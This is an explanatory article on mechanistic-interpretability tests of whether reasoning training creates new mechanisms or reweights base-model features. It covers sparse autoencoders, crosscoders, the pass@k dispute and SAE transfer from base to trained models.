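# Tests for whether reasoning training built a new mechanism or reweighted base-model features

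## Base models, reasoning training and the tools for comparing them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, which yields a base model. They then train the same network further, mostly on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, until it solves problems that the base model usually fails. This second stage changes the network's numerical weights but not its architecture, so a researcher with both sets of weights can run the two versions on the same text and compare them layer by layer.

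Researchers disagree about what reasoning training does. Some think the base model already had mechanisms for tasks such as checking a result or dropping a failed approach, and that training changed how often, how strongly and when they run. Others think some of the mechanisms are new. Deciding between these views requires a few tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

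### Inside the network

The models in question are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position the network holds a vector, a list of $d$ numbers ($d$ is 1,536 in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B), and this running vector is the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position without regard to the others. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out normalisation steps, as

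$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has added its share. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the token's initial embedding plus the sum of everything that earlier components added. After the last layer the network converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Because each layer adds its update to a running vector, a researcher can stop at some layer, subtract one model's vector from the other's or substitute a different vector, and then run the remaining layers as usual.

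### Two ways to make a reasoning model

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-known open examples of both methods. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which they trained by reinforcement learning (RL) directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Their algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes 16 answers. A rule-based checker rewards an answer for a correct final result and for keeping the reasoning inside designated tags. Each answer $i$ then gets an advantage,

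$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. The update makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less so. Nobody shows the model a worked solution. Over 10,400 training steps its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Its answers also grew much longer, with more verification and more use of the word "wait".

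The formula gives a reason to expect reweighting. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and only correctness is rewarded. The right answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so the training signal favours answers the model already produced a quarter of the time. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing. In a single step, then, RL can only amplify what the model already samples. But each step samples from a slightly different model, and thousands of small changes could add up to behaviour that the base model would practically never produce, so the argument doesn't settle whether training only reweights existing features.

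The second method is distillation. DeepSeek took smaller models from other developers and trained them for two to three passes over about 800,000 samples that it had curated with DeepSeek-R1, a successor to R1-Zero. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the update at each position raises the probability of the next token in the teacher's text. Every token supplies a training signal, even if the student would almost never have produced it, so distillation can directly teach behaviour that the student lacked. Whether it does so is again an empirical question, because the student may already have been able to do much of what the teacher demonstrates.

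A result about a distilled student is not a result about RL, even when the teacher was trained with RL. DeepSeek-R1's developers alternated between SFT and RL, starting with SFT on a few thousand example conversations and finishing with a second round of RL. The small R1-Distill models received only SFT. According to the review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that these students outperformed smaller models it had trained directly with RL.

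Off-the-shelf RL-trained and distilled models also differ in their training data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the training method. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base on the same mathematical data, one with RL and one with SFT. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, the base model scored 26.0%, the SFT copy 68.4% and the RL copy 77.0%. Outside mathematics, the two copies moved in opposite directions. On the science questions of SciQ, the base model's score of 78.5% fell to 51.8% after SFT and rose to 89.5% after RL. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on SciQ. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, RL raised the first model's score by 30 points but did not improve the second, which already scored 77.6% and ended at 76.1%. SFT lowered the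 second model's score to 30.1%. The harm from SFT looks more consistent across the two models than the gain from RL, and it suggests that the two methods change the network differently even when both improve its mathematics.

### Features and the dictionaries that estimate them

A comparison of raw vectors shows that two models differ without showing in what respect. Single neurons are of little help, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Interpretability researchers therefore work with features. A feature here is a direction in activation space that carries an interpretable signal, such as "the last step may be wrong". Under the linear representation hypothesis an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions,

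$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is a feature's direction and $\alpha_i$ its strength on the current token.

A network seems to need far more features than it has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that it represents them as directions that are nearly at right angles. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many such directions, though they interfere with each other somewhat. This would explain why single neurons respond to many unrelated things. Barez and colleagues treat both superposition and the idea that features are directions as useful approximations, and they cite representations that are not linear. A test that searches only for directions could miss a change that took another form.

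The standard tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on one model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}$$

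Here the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned weights and $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction that this latent adds to the reconstruction. With $d$ = 1,536 and an expansion factor of 8, the dictionary has 12,288 latents. Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the total activity of the latents, so the SAE learns to rebuild each activation from a few of them. A common variant, the Top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents, with $k$ often between 32 and 150.

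A latent is an estimate of a feature and can be a bad one. One check is to retrain the dictionary from a different random start and count how many latents reappear. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this five times with a very small SAE of 15 latents and found a match for 93.3% of them on average. For large SAEs, they cite a matching rate of only about 30%. A latent that appears in one large dictionary but not another may therefore reflect the random start rather than the models.

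A crosscoder extends the SAE to two models. In the standard design that *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes, it computes one shared set of latents from both models' activations and reconstructs each model's activation with a separate decoder. The relative size of a latent's two decoder vectors is used to score how far the latent belongs to one model or to both.

### Interventions and a distance between outputs

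A direction can be present in a model's activations without the model using it, so researchers test its effect by intervening. They add the direction, called a steering vector $v$, to the residual stream while the model generates text, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The simplest way to compute $v$ is to take the average activation on text that shows some behaviour and subtract the average on text that does not. If adding $v$ makes a model double back on its own work more often, then $v$ has a causal influence on backtracking. But the model may not ordinarily rely on $v$, since a large enough $\alpha$ can produce a behaviour through some unintended pathway.

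In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on a prompt, replaces one component's output with a value from another run, then continues the computation. The component's effect is the resulting drop in some score, such as how much more likely the model is to give the correct answer than a wrong one. The replacement usually comes from the same model on an altered prompt. It can also come from the other model in a transplant, because a base model and the reasoning model trained from it have activation vectors of the same length at every layer.

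Interventions change the model's output distribution, and the usual measure of how much is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next token $x$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose that after a line of algebra the reasoning model gives "Wait" and "So" a probability of 0.5 each, while the base model gives "Wait" 0.1 and "So" 0.9. With the reasoning model as $P$, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.80 − 0.29, about 0.51 nats. With the models swapped it is 0.37, so a reported value is hard to interpret without its direction. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, but the formula doesn't set a threshold for how large a value must be to matter.

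GRPO also uses KL divergence during training, as a small penalty on the model's divergence from a reference copy. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift from the base without keeping the final model close to it.

### Comparing two versions of one model

Model diffing is the study of how two versions of a network differ internally. Barez and colleagues include both features or circuits that only one model has and changes in how the models use those they share. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Most of the evidence on reasoning training comes from a handful of model pairs. The "B" in their names stands for billions of parameters.

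| Base model | Reasoning model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 |
| Qwen base models | Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B to 32B | RL |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | RL-trained versions of the same model | RL |

DeepSeek built its 70B student on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, so comparing the student with the plain pretrained model would mix the effects of two rounds of training. The 8B pair avoids this problem because the student started from the plain pretrained model. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) is one of the studies that compare this pair, using a crosscoder on the residual stream after layer 15.

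Test scores alone have not settled what reasoning training adds. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a finding that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem, which suggests that the base models already had the ability. They also describe a study in which RL-trained models reached solutions absent from the base model's output. Neither result identifies the computation behind a correct answer. A base model might succeed once in several hundred attempts by a different method from the trained model's, and a solution missing from its samples might still use only operations it already had.

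Whether reasoning training built new mechanisms or reweighted existing ones determines how far existing interpretability tools carry over. Llama Scope is a published set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. If distillation only changed how strongly and how often existing features fire, those SAEs should still describe R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and a safety monitor built on their latents may keep working. If distillation created a feature with no counterpart among those latents, the SAE would either leave it in the reconstruction error or spread it over latents that mean something else, and the monitor could miss it.

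## What "new" and "reweighted" can mean

A mechanism detects a condition, writes a feature and takes effect when later layers act on that feature. Training can change one of these parts without changing the others, so a "new mechanism" can mean several things. The network might write along a direction it never used before, or along an old direction under a new condition. A later layer might respond to an old direction that it used to ignore. Or the network might compute something new from a combination of old directions. Reweighting changes only how strongly, how often or when the network uses existing features, and adds no feature or connection.

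Researchers use "new" for changes at different levels and do not always say which they mean. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) report in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* that SFT creates new connections. They drew 256 answers per problem from each model, grouped similar sentences into 2,000 clusters and linked two clusters whenever an answer moved from one to the other. These connections are therefore between kinds of sentence in the output, and a change of strength inside the network could be enough to produce them. Hu and colleagues describe circuit analyses in which SFT and distillation recruit many new attention heads and GRPO recruits far fewer. Those heads were already in the base model but newly contribute to reasoning, which could reflect either a stronger signal or a new connection.

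### Five invented cases

A toy model keeps these possibilities apart. Suppose that at some middle layer a base model uses only two features, with directions $e_1$ and $e_2$ of length one and at right angles, so that

$$h = a_1e_1 + a_2e_2$$

Let $e_1$ mean "the last step may be wrong". The base model sets $a_1 = 1$ after a line that contradicts an earlier one, and 0 otherwise. Let $e_2$ mean "a candidate answer is on the page", with $a_2$ also 0 or 1. Later layers use $e_1$ to make the model more likely to recompute the line, but not to make it more likely to write "Wait". Reasoning training then makes one of five changes.

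| Case | What the trained model does |
|---|---|
| A. Gain | Writes $e_1$ twice as strongly: $a_1$ is 2 wherever it was 1 |
| B. Timing | Sets $a_1 = 1$ after any long calculation, where the base model left it at 0 |
| C. Rewiring | Computes the same $h$, but a later layer now reads $e_1$ and promotes "Wait" |
| D. Composition | Detects $e_1$ and $e_2$ together and writes a further amount of both |
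| E. New direction | Writes along $e_3$, at right angles to $e_1$ and $e_2$, which the base model never used |

In case C, the network's logit for "Wait" (its score before conversion to a probability) is $b + w(e_1 \cdot h)$. The weight $w$ is 0 in the base model and 2 in the trained one. When $e_1$ is active, the odds of "Wait" rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, even though the activation at the middle layer is identical in both models.

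In case D the trained model adds

$$\max(0,\; a_1 + a_2 - 1)\,(e_1 + e_2)$$

If only one feature is active, this is zero. If both are active, their strengths go from (1, 1) to (2, 2). No fixed rescaling can do that, because a rescaling that leaves each feature unchanged when it occurs alone also leaves their sum unchanged. This requires a non-linear step that detects when both features are active, such as an MLP neuron with a threshold.

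### Which of the five deserve the word

Case A is reweighting, even though it can make the trained model run a computation that the base model never ran. For example, a later neuron that switches on only when $a_1$ exceeds 1.5 never fired in the base model and now fires regularly. Someone could call that new, but the neuron and its connections existed before training, and a researcher could have activated it by doubling $e_1$ by hand.

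Whether case B counts as reweighting depends on how training changed the timing. If the detector for $e_1$ already gave long calculations a score just below its threshold, and training lowered the threshold, the change is reweighting. This would fit the thesis of Venhoff and colleagues that reasoning models learn when to use what the base model could already do. If the base model did not track how long a calculation had run, training would have had to build a detector, and the ability to pick the right moment may be most of what training added.

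*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this last point. The paper compares Qwen3-4B-Base with a GRPO-trained version on 120 AIME problems. The RL-trained model used "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" each time it began a section header after a formula lowered its accuracy from 10.00% to 4.48%. This rule was crude and acted from outside the network, so the experiment doesn't test for an internal detector, but it does show that a change in timing alone is not necessarily small.

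In an intermediate version of case B, the base model tracked the length of a calculation for some other purpose, and training connected that signal to $e_1$. This is rewiring one step earlier in the network, and it belongs with case C.

Case C has a good claim to be new. Nothing in the base model turned a suspected error into "Wait", so the whole computation did not exist, though its parts did. The best objection is that weights in a real network are almost never exactly zero. If $w$ was 0.02 in the base model and training multiplied it by 100, then rewiring is a gain change applied to a connection instead of a feature. The objection is right that there is no sharp boundary, so anyone who claims a new connection needs to state a threshold. But case C still differs from case A, because a weight of 0.02 shifts the odds of "Wait" by 2%, too little for the base model's behaviour to depend on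 it. A possible real example of case C is the backtracking direction that, according to Ward and colleagues, already exists in base models.

People disagree more about case D. The model responds to a conjunction in a way that separate adjustments to $e_1$ and $e_2$ cannot reproduce, and some part of the network computes a quantity that no part computed before. That seems enough to call the detector new, though it may be very small. The objection is that networks combine features all the time, so if every new combination counts as a new mechanism, almost any fine-tuning builds some and the term is of little use. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on synthetic tasks, RL generalised beyond its training problems if SFT had first taught the model the elementary skills, but not if SFT had used whole reasoning traces. One could say that RL there merely organised skills the model already had.

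In case E, the feature is new if $e_3$ carries information that the base model lacked. But $e_3$ might only duplicate something the base model already represented along another direction. It might also have no effect, if no later layer reads it, in which case training has added a feature without completing a mechanism. The claim that the base model "never used" $e_3$ always rests on a finite sample of text.

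Cases C and D can give a model new mechanisms made entirely of old features, so a researcher who counts only new directions will miss both cases.

### The pass@k dispute

A capability is something a model can do, and it can be demonstrated only through behaviour. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 256$, this is 0.92.

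Under the strict definition in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), training expands capability if the trained model can solve some problem that the base model can't solve with any number of attempts. More reliable success on a problem that both can solve is only an efficiency improvement. No experiment can apply this definition literally. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so it would eventually write any answer unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. In practice, "cannot solve" means "did not solve in $k$ attempts", with $k$ between 100 and a few thousand.

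The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker scores the answers. On mathematics, the RL-trained models led at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. The curves for code and visual problems were similar. The distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed above its base model throughout. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR stays within what the base model can already do, while distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns.

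They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, to check whether the base model could have written the RL-trained model's answers. For two AIME problems, the base model gave those answers perplexities as low as those of its own more typical answers. But an average over a long text can hide a few decisive tokens. If the base model gives 960 tokens of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9 and the other 40 a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is only 1.33, but the chance of making all 40 unlikely choices is $10^{-80}$.

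Lucky guesses are a further difficulty. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a probability task with only 30 possible answers, on which a base model reached a pass@k of 1 after 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among the 30 would find the right answer within 128 attempts about 99% of the time. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this problem and read the reasoning by hand. Of 25 very hard GSM8K problems that the base model solved at least once, 24 had at least one valid chain of thought. Guessing may therefore inflate the pass@k curves on some benchmarks, but it doesn't explain the whole effect.

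It was less clear that the curves really cross. If $P$ and $Q$ are the success probabilities of the starting model and the RL-trained model on a randomly drawn problem, the gap between the curves is

$$D(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-P)^k - (1-Q)^k\right]$$

and a crossover needs good evidence that $D$ is positive at some small $k$ and negative at a larger one. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, applied this standard to nine public RLVR models under common limits on answer length. Only one narrowly passed, and it no longer did so after correction for the number of tests. Answer length was a large part of the trouble. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one starting model ran out of room in 30.6% of its answers and its RL-trained version in 12.2%, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong.

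With a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 1,060 fresh competition problems, the curves for two 1.5B models did cross those of their base models. One model gained 7.6 points at $k = 1$ and lost 2.0 at $k = 128$. Two 7B models showed no reliable loss. All four had started from distilled students, so their "base" was already a reasoning model. Yang also trained models directly from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around $k = 200$ and stayed behind up to 4,096, while an SFT version stayed ahead throughout. This controlled comparison supports the contrast that Yue and colleagues drew between RL and distillation, but the curves do not always cross. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical result that the curves must cross when the losses from RL extend into a tail of very hard problems that the base model still occasionally solves,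 but otherwise need not.

In Yang's data, the starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, one had 105 successes and the other had none. Among problems that the starting model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, most of those still solvable after RL became several times easier. The deficit at large $k$ came from the 2% to 3% of the starting model's solved problems on which the RL-trained model settled on one wrong answer and repeated it. It still failed on most of these when given a correct opening of up to 4,096 tokens.

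A falling pass@256 can therefore hide gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed 256 times out of 256. Some became solvable during ordinary RL, while a larger number of others stopped being solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. The stronger evidence is that when they restricted updates to problems on which all eight training attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Those updates never reinforced a correct answer and could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which seems more like reweighting than building a new mechanism.

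A little help from a teacher produced a larger change. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave each model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability, then trained it with GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary RLVR changed it by −0.5 points. Because the training included a teacher's solutions, the gain can't be attributed to RL alone.

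These results don't settle what happened inside the networks, because a new capability and a new mechanism can each occur without the other. In case A (pure gain), suppose a problem can be solved only if the model recomputes at four separate steps, and the base model does so with probability 0.05 at each. It succeeds about six times in a million attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.16%. If doubling $e_1$ raises each probability to 0.5, the success rate becomes 6.25% and pass@256 is practically 100%. By any practical test, the model has gained a new capability, although it has no new feature, detector or connection.

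The reverse is just as easy to construct. A model could acquire the rewiring of case C and use it to catch errors on problems it already solved occasionally, while the same training fixed it on wrong answers to other problems. Its pass@256 would fall even though it had gained a new connection. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in model outputs, where an RL-trained model's own coverage understated what its token choices could contribute. They let Qwen3-4B-Base write an answer but substituted the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. At $k = 256$ the base model solved 61.64% of the problems, the RL-trained model 61.40% and the hybrid 67.50%. The hybrid's lead over the base model could still be chance, but its lead over the RL-trained model is statistically significant.

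### What an operational criterion needs

Words like "new" and "suffices" become testable only with an operational criterion. It consists of a measured quantity, a floor, a ceiling, a threshold that the researchers fix in advance, and a stated inference from each outcome. With a measured quantity $M$, the recovered fraction is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{intervention}} - M_{\text{floor}}}{M_{\text{ceiling}} - M_{\text{floor}}}$$

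so that 0 means the intervention achieved nothing and 1 means it closed the whole gap.

In the token-substitution experiment, for example, accuracy with one attempt was 10.00% for the base model (the floor) and 19.32% for the RL-trained model (the ceiling). The hybrid scored 18.44%, a recovered fraction of 90.5%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model habitually does, recovered 35% of the gap by itself.

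The fraction depends on which score is used as the floor. In a control, Zhang and colleagues kept the "Alright" opening and the same rule for choosing positions, but inserted the base model's most likely token instead of the RL-trained model's. This scored 14.74%. Using that score as the floor lowers the fraction from 90.5% to 81%, and the fraction then measures only how much the RL-trained model's particular tokens contribute after the opening.

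Zhang and colleagues used the fraction to compare interventions and did not set a threshold for success. The estimate would have met a threshold of 80% set in advance, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 77.0% to 108.6%, so it would have failed a stricter rule requiring the lower end to reach 80% too. Meeting or missing a threshold means little if researchers chose it after seeing such numbers.

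Under the stated inference, a pass supports only the conclusion that choices at a small share of positions can account for most of the gain. It does not show that the base model could have made those choices, because the RL-trained model ran at every step to supply them. A fail would have meant that these substitutions were not enough, but it would not have shown that the rest of the gain needs a new mechanism.

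Some results should count as neither new nor reweighted. In one of Yang's comparisons, with 1,000 problems and 256 answers to each, the test had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size the data suggested, so finding no significant loss there is weak evidence that none occurred. A usable criterion therefore includes an undecided outcome and an advance calculation of how much data would be needed to avoid it.

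### From old features to "nothing new was built"

A common line of reasoning runs from a good reconstruction to the absence of new mechanisms. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. On the text tested, every activation of the reasoning model is a combination of the base model's features.
2. If so, training added no new feature direction.
3. If it added no new direction, then detectors the base model already had set the strengths of the old ones.
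4. If the directions and their detectors are old, later layers respond to them as they did in the base model.
5. A mechanism consists only of a detector, a direction and a later response.

It would follow that reasoning training built no new mechanism. The argument is valid, and all its premises are true in case A. Case E gives reason to doubt the first premise, provided the reconstruction is accurate enough to reveal that $e_3$ is missing.

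Case D breaks the third premise. When both features are active, the trained model's activation is $2e_1 + 2e_2$, which the base model's two features describe exactly. But the extra strength comes from a detector for the conjunction, which the base model lacked. Case B breaks the same premise if its new timing depends on a condition that the base model did not track.

Case C breaks the fourth. The activation at the middle layer is the same as before, so the reconstruction is exactly as good as it was for the base model, but the later layer responds to that activation differently. Reconstructing the activations at every layer does not repair the argument. The new response appears in the later activation as a push along the direction that promotes "Wait", but the base model also writes "Wait" occasionally, so it already has that direction, and its dictionary can describe the later activation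 too. The change is that the "Wait" direction now follows $e_1$, and a test that reconstructs one activation at a time does not measure that relation.

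## Reconstructing reasoning-model activations with a base-trained dictionary

The argument that reasoning training built nothing new because the model's features are old assumes that every activation of the reasoning model is a combination of the base model's features. Researchers can test this assumption with a sparse autoencoder trained only on the base model. If the reasoning model uses a direction that the base model never used, the autoencoder's dictionary of base-model directions should fail to reproduce part of the reasoning model's activations.

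### How the test works

The test has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on the base model's residual stream at one layer, usually on web text.
2. Freeze the SAE, so that its weights cannot adapt to another model.
3. Have the reasoning model write chains of thought for a set of problems.
4. Run the reasoning model over that text and record its activation $x$ at the same layer for every token.
5. Pass each $x$ through the frozen SAE to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and measure how much of the variation the reconstruction misses.

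The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. The fraction of variance explained is 1 − FVU. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is what one would get by predicting the mean for every token.

In the toy model with features $e_1$ and $e_2$, a perfect SAE for the base model would have an FVU of 0. The FVU would stay at 0 if training changed only the strength, timing, wiring or combination of the two features. If training added a direction $e_3$ that carried 5% of the variance, FVU would rise to 0.05. This is why researchers usually infer that good reconstruction suggests old features and poor reconstruction suggests new ones. Both inferences are weaker with real SAEs, because an SAE makes errors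 even on the model it was trained on and FVU averages over many tokens and directions.

### Transfer from base models to chat models

Researchers first ran the test in 2024 on chat models. One group trained two SAEs on layer 16 of the residual stream, one for Mistral-7B and one for its chat version, each with about 131,000 latents, and then swapped them. When the group replaced the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted web text almost as well as it did with its own SAE's reconstructions, but the base SAE activated more latents per token. A much smaller pair, built on Qwen1.5-0.5B, gave similar results.

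Less than 1% of tokens, mostly the first token of a text, had unusually long activation vectors. The SAEs reconstructed these so badly in the other model that the group left them out of most measurements. The SAE for the first-generation Gemma 2B did not transfer at all, apparently because chat training had changed that model's weights unusually heavily. For Mistral, retraining the base SAE on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations made it about as good, measured on all tokens, as a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million.

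*Do Sparse Autoencoders Transfer Across Base and Finetuned LLMs?* (2024), a NeurIPS workshop project, tested SAE transfer between Gemma-2B and a version fine-tuned for coding, and between Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned for mathematics. SAEs transferred better when the two models' activations were more alike. This suggests that an SAE may pass the test simply because fine-tuning barely changed the activations.

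In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation on six base and chat pairs from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained Top-k SAEs with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active per token, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. To separate the effect of the text from that of the model, they changed one at a time. Switching the base model's input from web text to chat text raised FVU by about 5%, and switching to the chat model on the same chat text added another 2–3%, so roughly two-thirds of the apparent drift came from the text. The Qwen2.5 pairs showed very little loss at either stage, which they attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

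They then looked for tokens of web text on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, so the activations were not simply identical. On these tokens they calculated

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\|x_{\text{chat}}-\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\|x_{\text{chat}}-x_{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

with both squared distances averaged over tokens. The ratio lay between 0.3 and 0.7. Since it was below 1, the base SAE described the chat activation better than the base model's own activation did, and it did so largely with different latents: only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of learning new ones.

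The ratio supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. It shows that the SAE's remaining error was 30% to 70% as large as the whole change made by fine-tuning, so the error could easily contain a new direction. Galichin and colleagues also list reasoning among the behaviours they did not test.

### Results on models trained with RL

The nearest result for a reasoning model comes from *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a training method thatTrains an SAE on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and keeps it frozen while the model is trained with RL. A token gained credit if its SAE latents resembled those in correct answers to the same question more than those in incorrect ones. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 38.7%, compared with 35.6% for ordinary GRPO and 36.5% when raw activations were compared instead of latents. The base dictionary evidently still carried useful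 information about the model as it changed, but this doesn't show whether RL also created something outside the dictionary.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, report FVU across an RL run, though their dictionary was not base-trained. They trained one SAE on pooled activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its RL checkpoints, then used it to measure every checkpoint. From the start to step 600, FVU at layer 27 rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, while the overlap between the active latents and those active at the start fell to 0.716.

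That result is weak evidence that RL only changed the proportions of old features. The dictionary had RL activations in its training data, so it could have learned a new feature and then reconstructed it well. It also left over half the variance unexplained even before RL. Du and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the measurement would miss a mechanism that runs only during the chain of thought.

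Both experiments used RL, and distillation may well behave differently.

### Why a fail is ambiguous

If the base SAE had an FVU of 0.15 on the base model's activations on web text and 0.22 on the reasoning model's activations on chains of thought, the gap would not necessarily come from new features.

The most basic control is to run the same SAE on the base model while it reads the same reasoning traces. The SAE's own error and the novelty of the text then affect both measurements, so only the remaining difference can come from reasoning training. The text affects reconstruction even within a single model. In the 2024 Mistral experiments, both SAEs reconstructed instruction-following answers less well than web text, including the chat model's SAE on the chat model's own answers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE features for whether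 a question is answerable generalised inconsistently to other datasets.

A fresh SAE trained on the reasoning model shows how well a dictionary of that size can reconstruct the model's activations. It could be trained on OpenThoughts-114K, a collection of reasoning traces generated by DeepSeek-R1, as an SAE was in *From Outcome to Representation* (2026). The fresh SAE should match the base SAE in number of latents, sparsity and amount of training. Preferably, it should be trained from several random starts, since dictionaries vary between runs.

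The fresh SAE has an unfair advantage, however, because it has trained on reasoning text as well as on the reasoning model. The comparison by Galichin and colleagues has the same problem. Their transferred base SAEs were about 9% worse than fresh chat SAEs, but only the chat SAEs had trained on chat text. Training another SAE on the base model's activations on reasoning traces would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model. The FVU values below are invented.

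| SAE trained on | Applied to | FVU | What the value includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, web text | Base model, web text | 0.15 | The SAE's own error |
| Base model, web text | Base model, traces | 0.20 | Own error and unfamiliar text |
| Base model, web text | Reasoning model, traces | 0.22 | Own error, unfamiliar text and reasoning training |
| Base model, traces | Reasoning model, traces | 0.16 | Error of a base dictionary that knows the text |
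| Reasoning model, traces | Reasoning model, traces | 0.15 | Error of a fresh dictionary |

In this example, the text accounts for 0.05 of the 0.07 gap. A base dictionary trained on the traces, without access to the reasoning model, removes nearly all of the remaining 0.02. If that dictionary had scored 0.21 instead of 0.16, the case for new directions would be much stronger.

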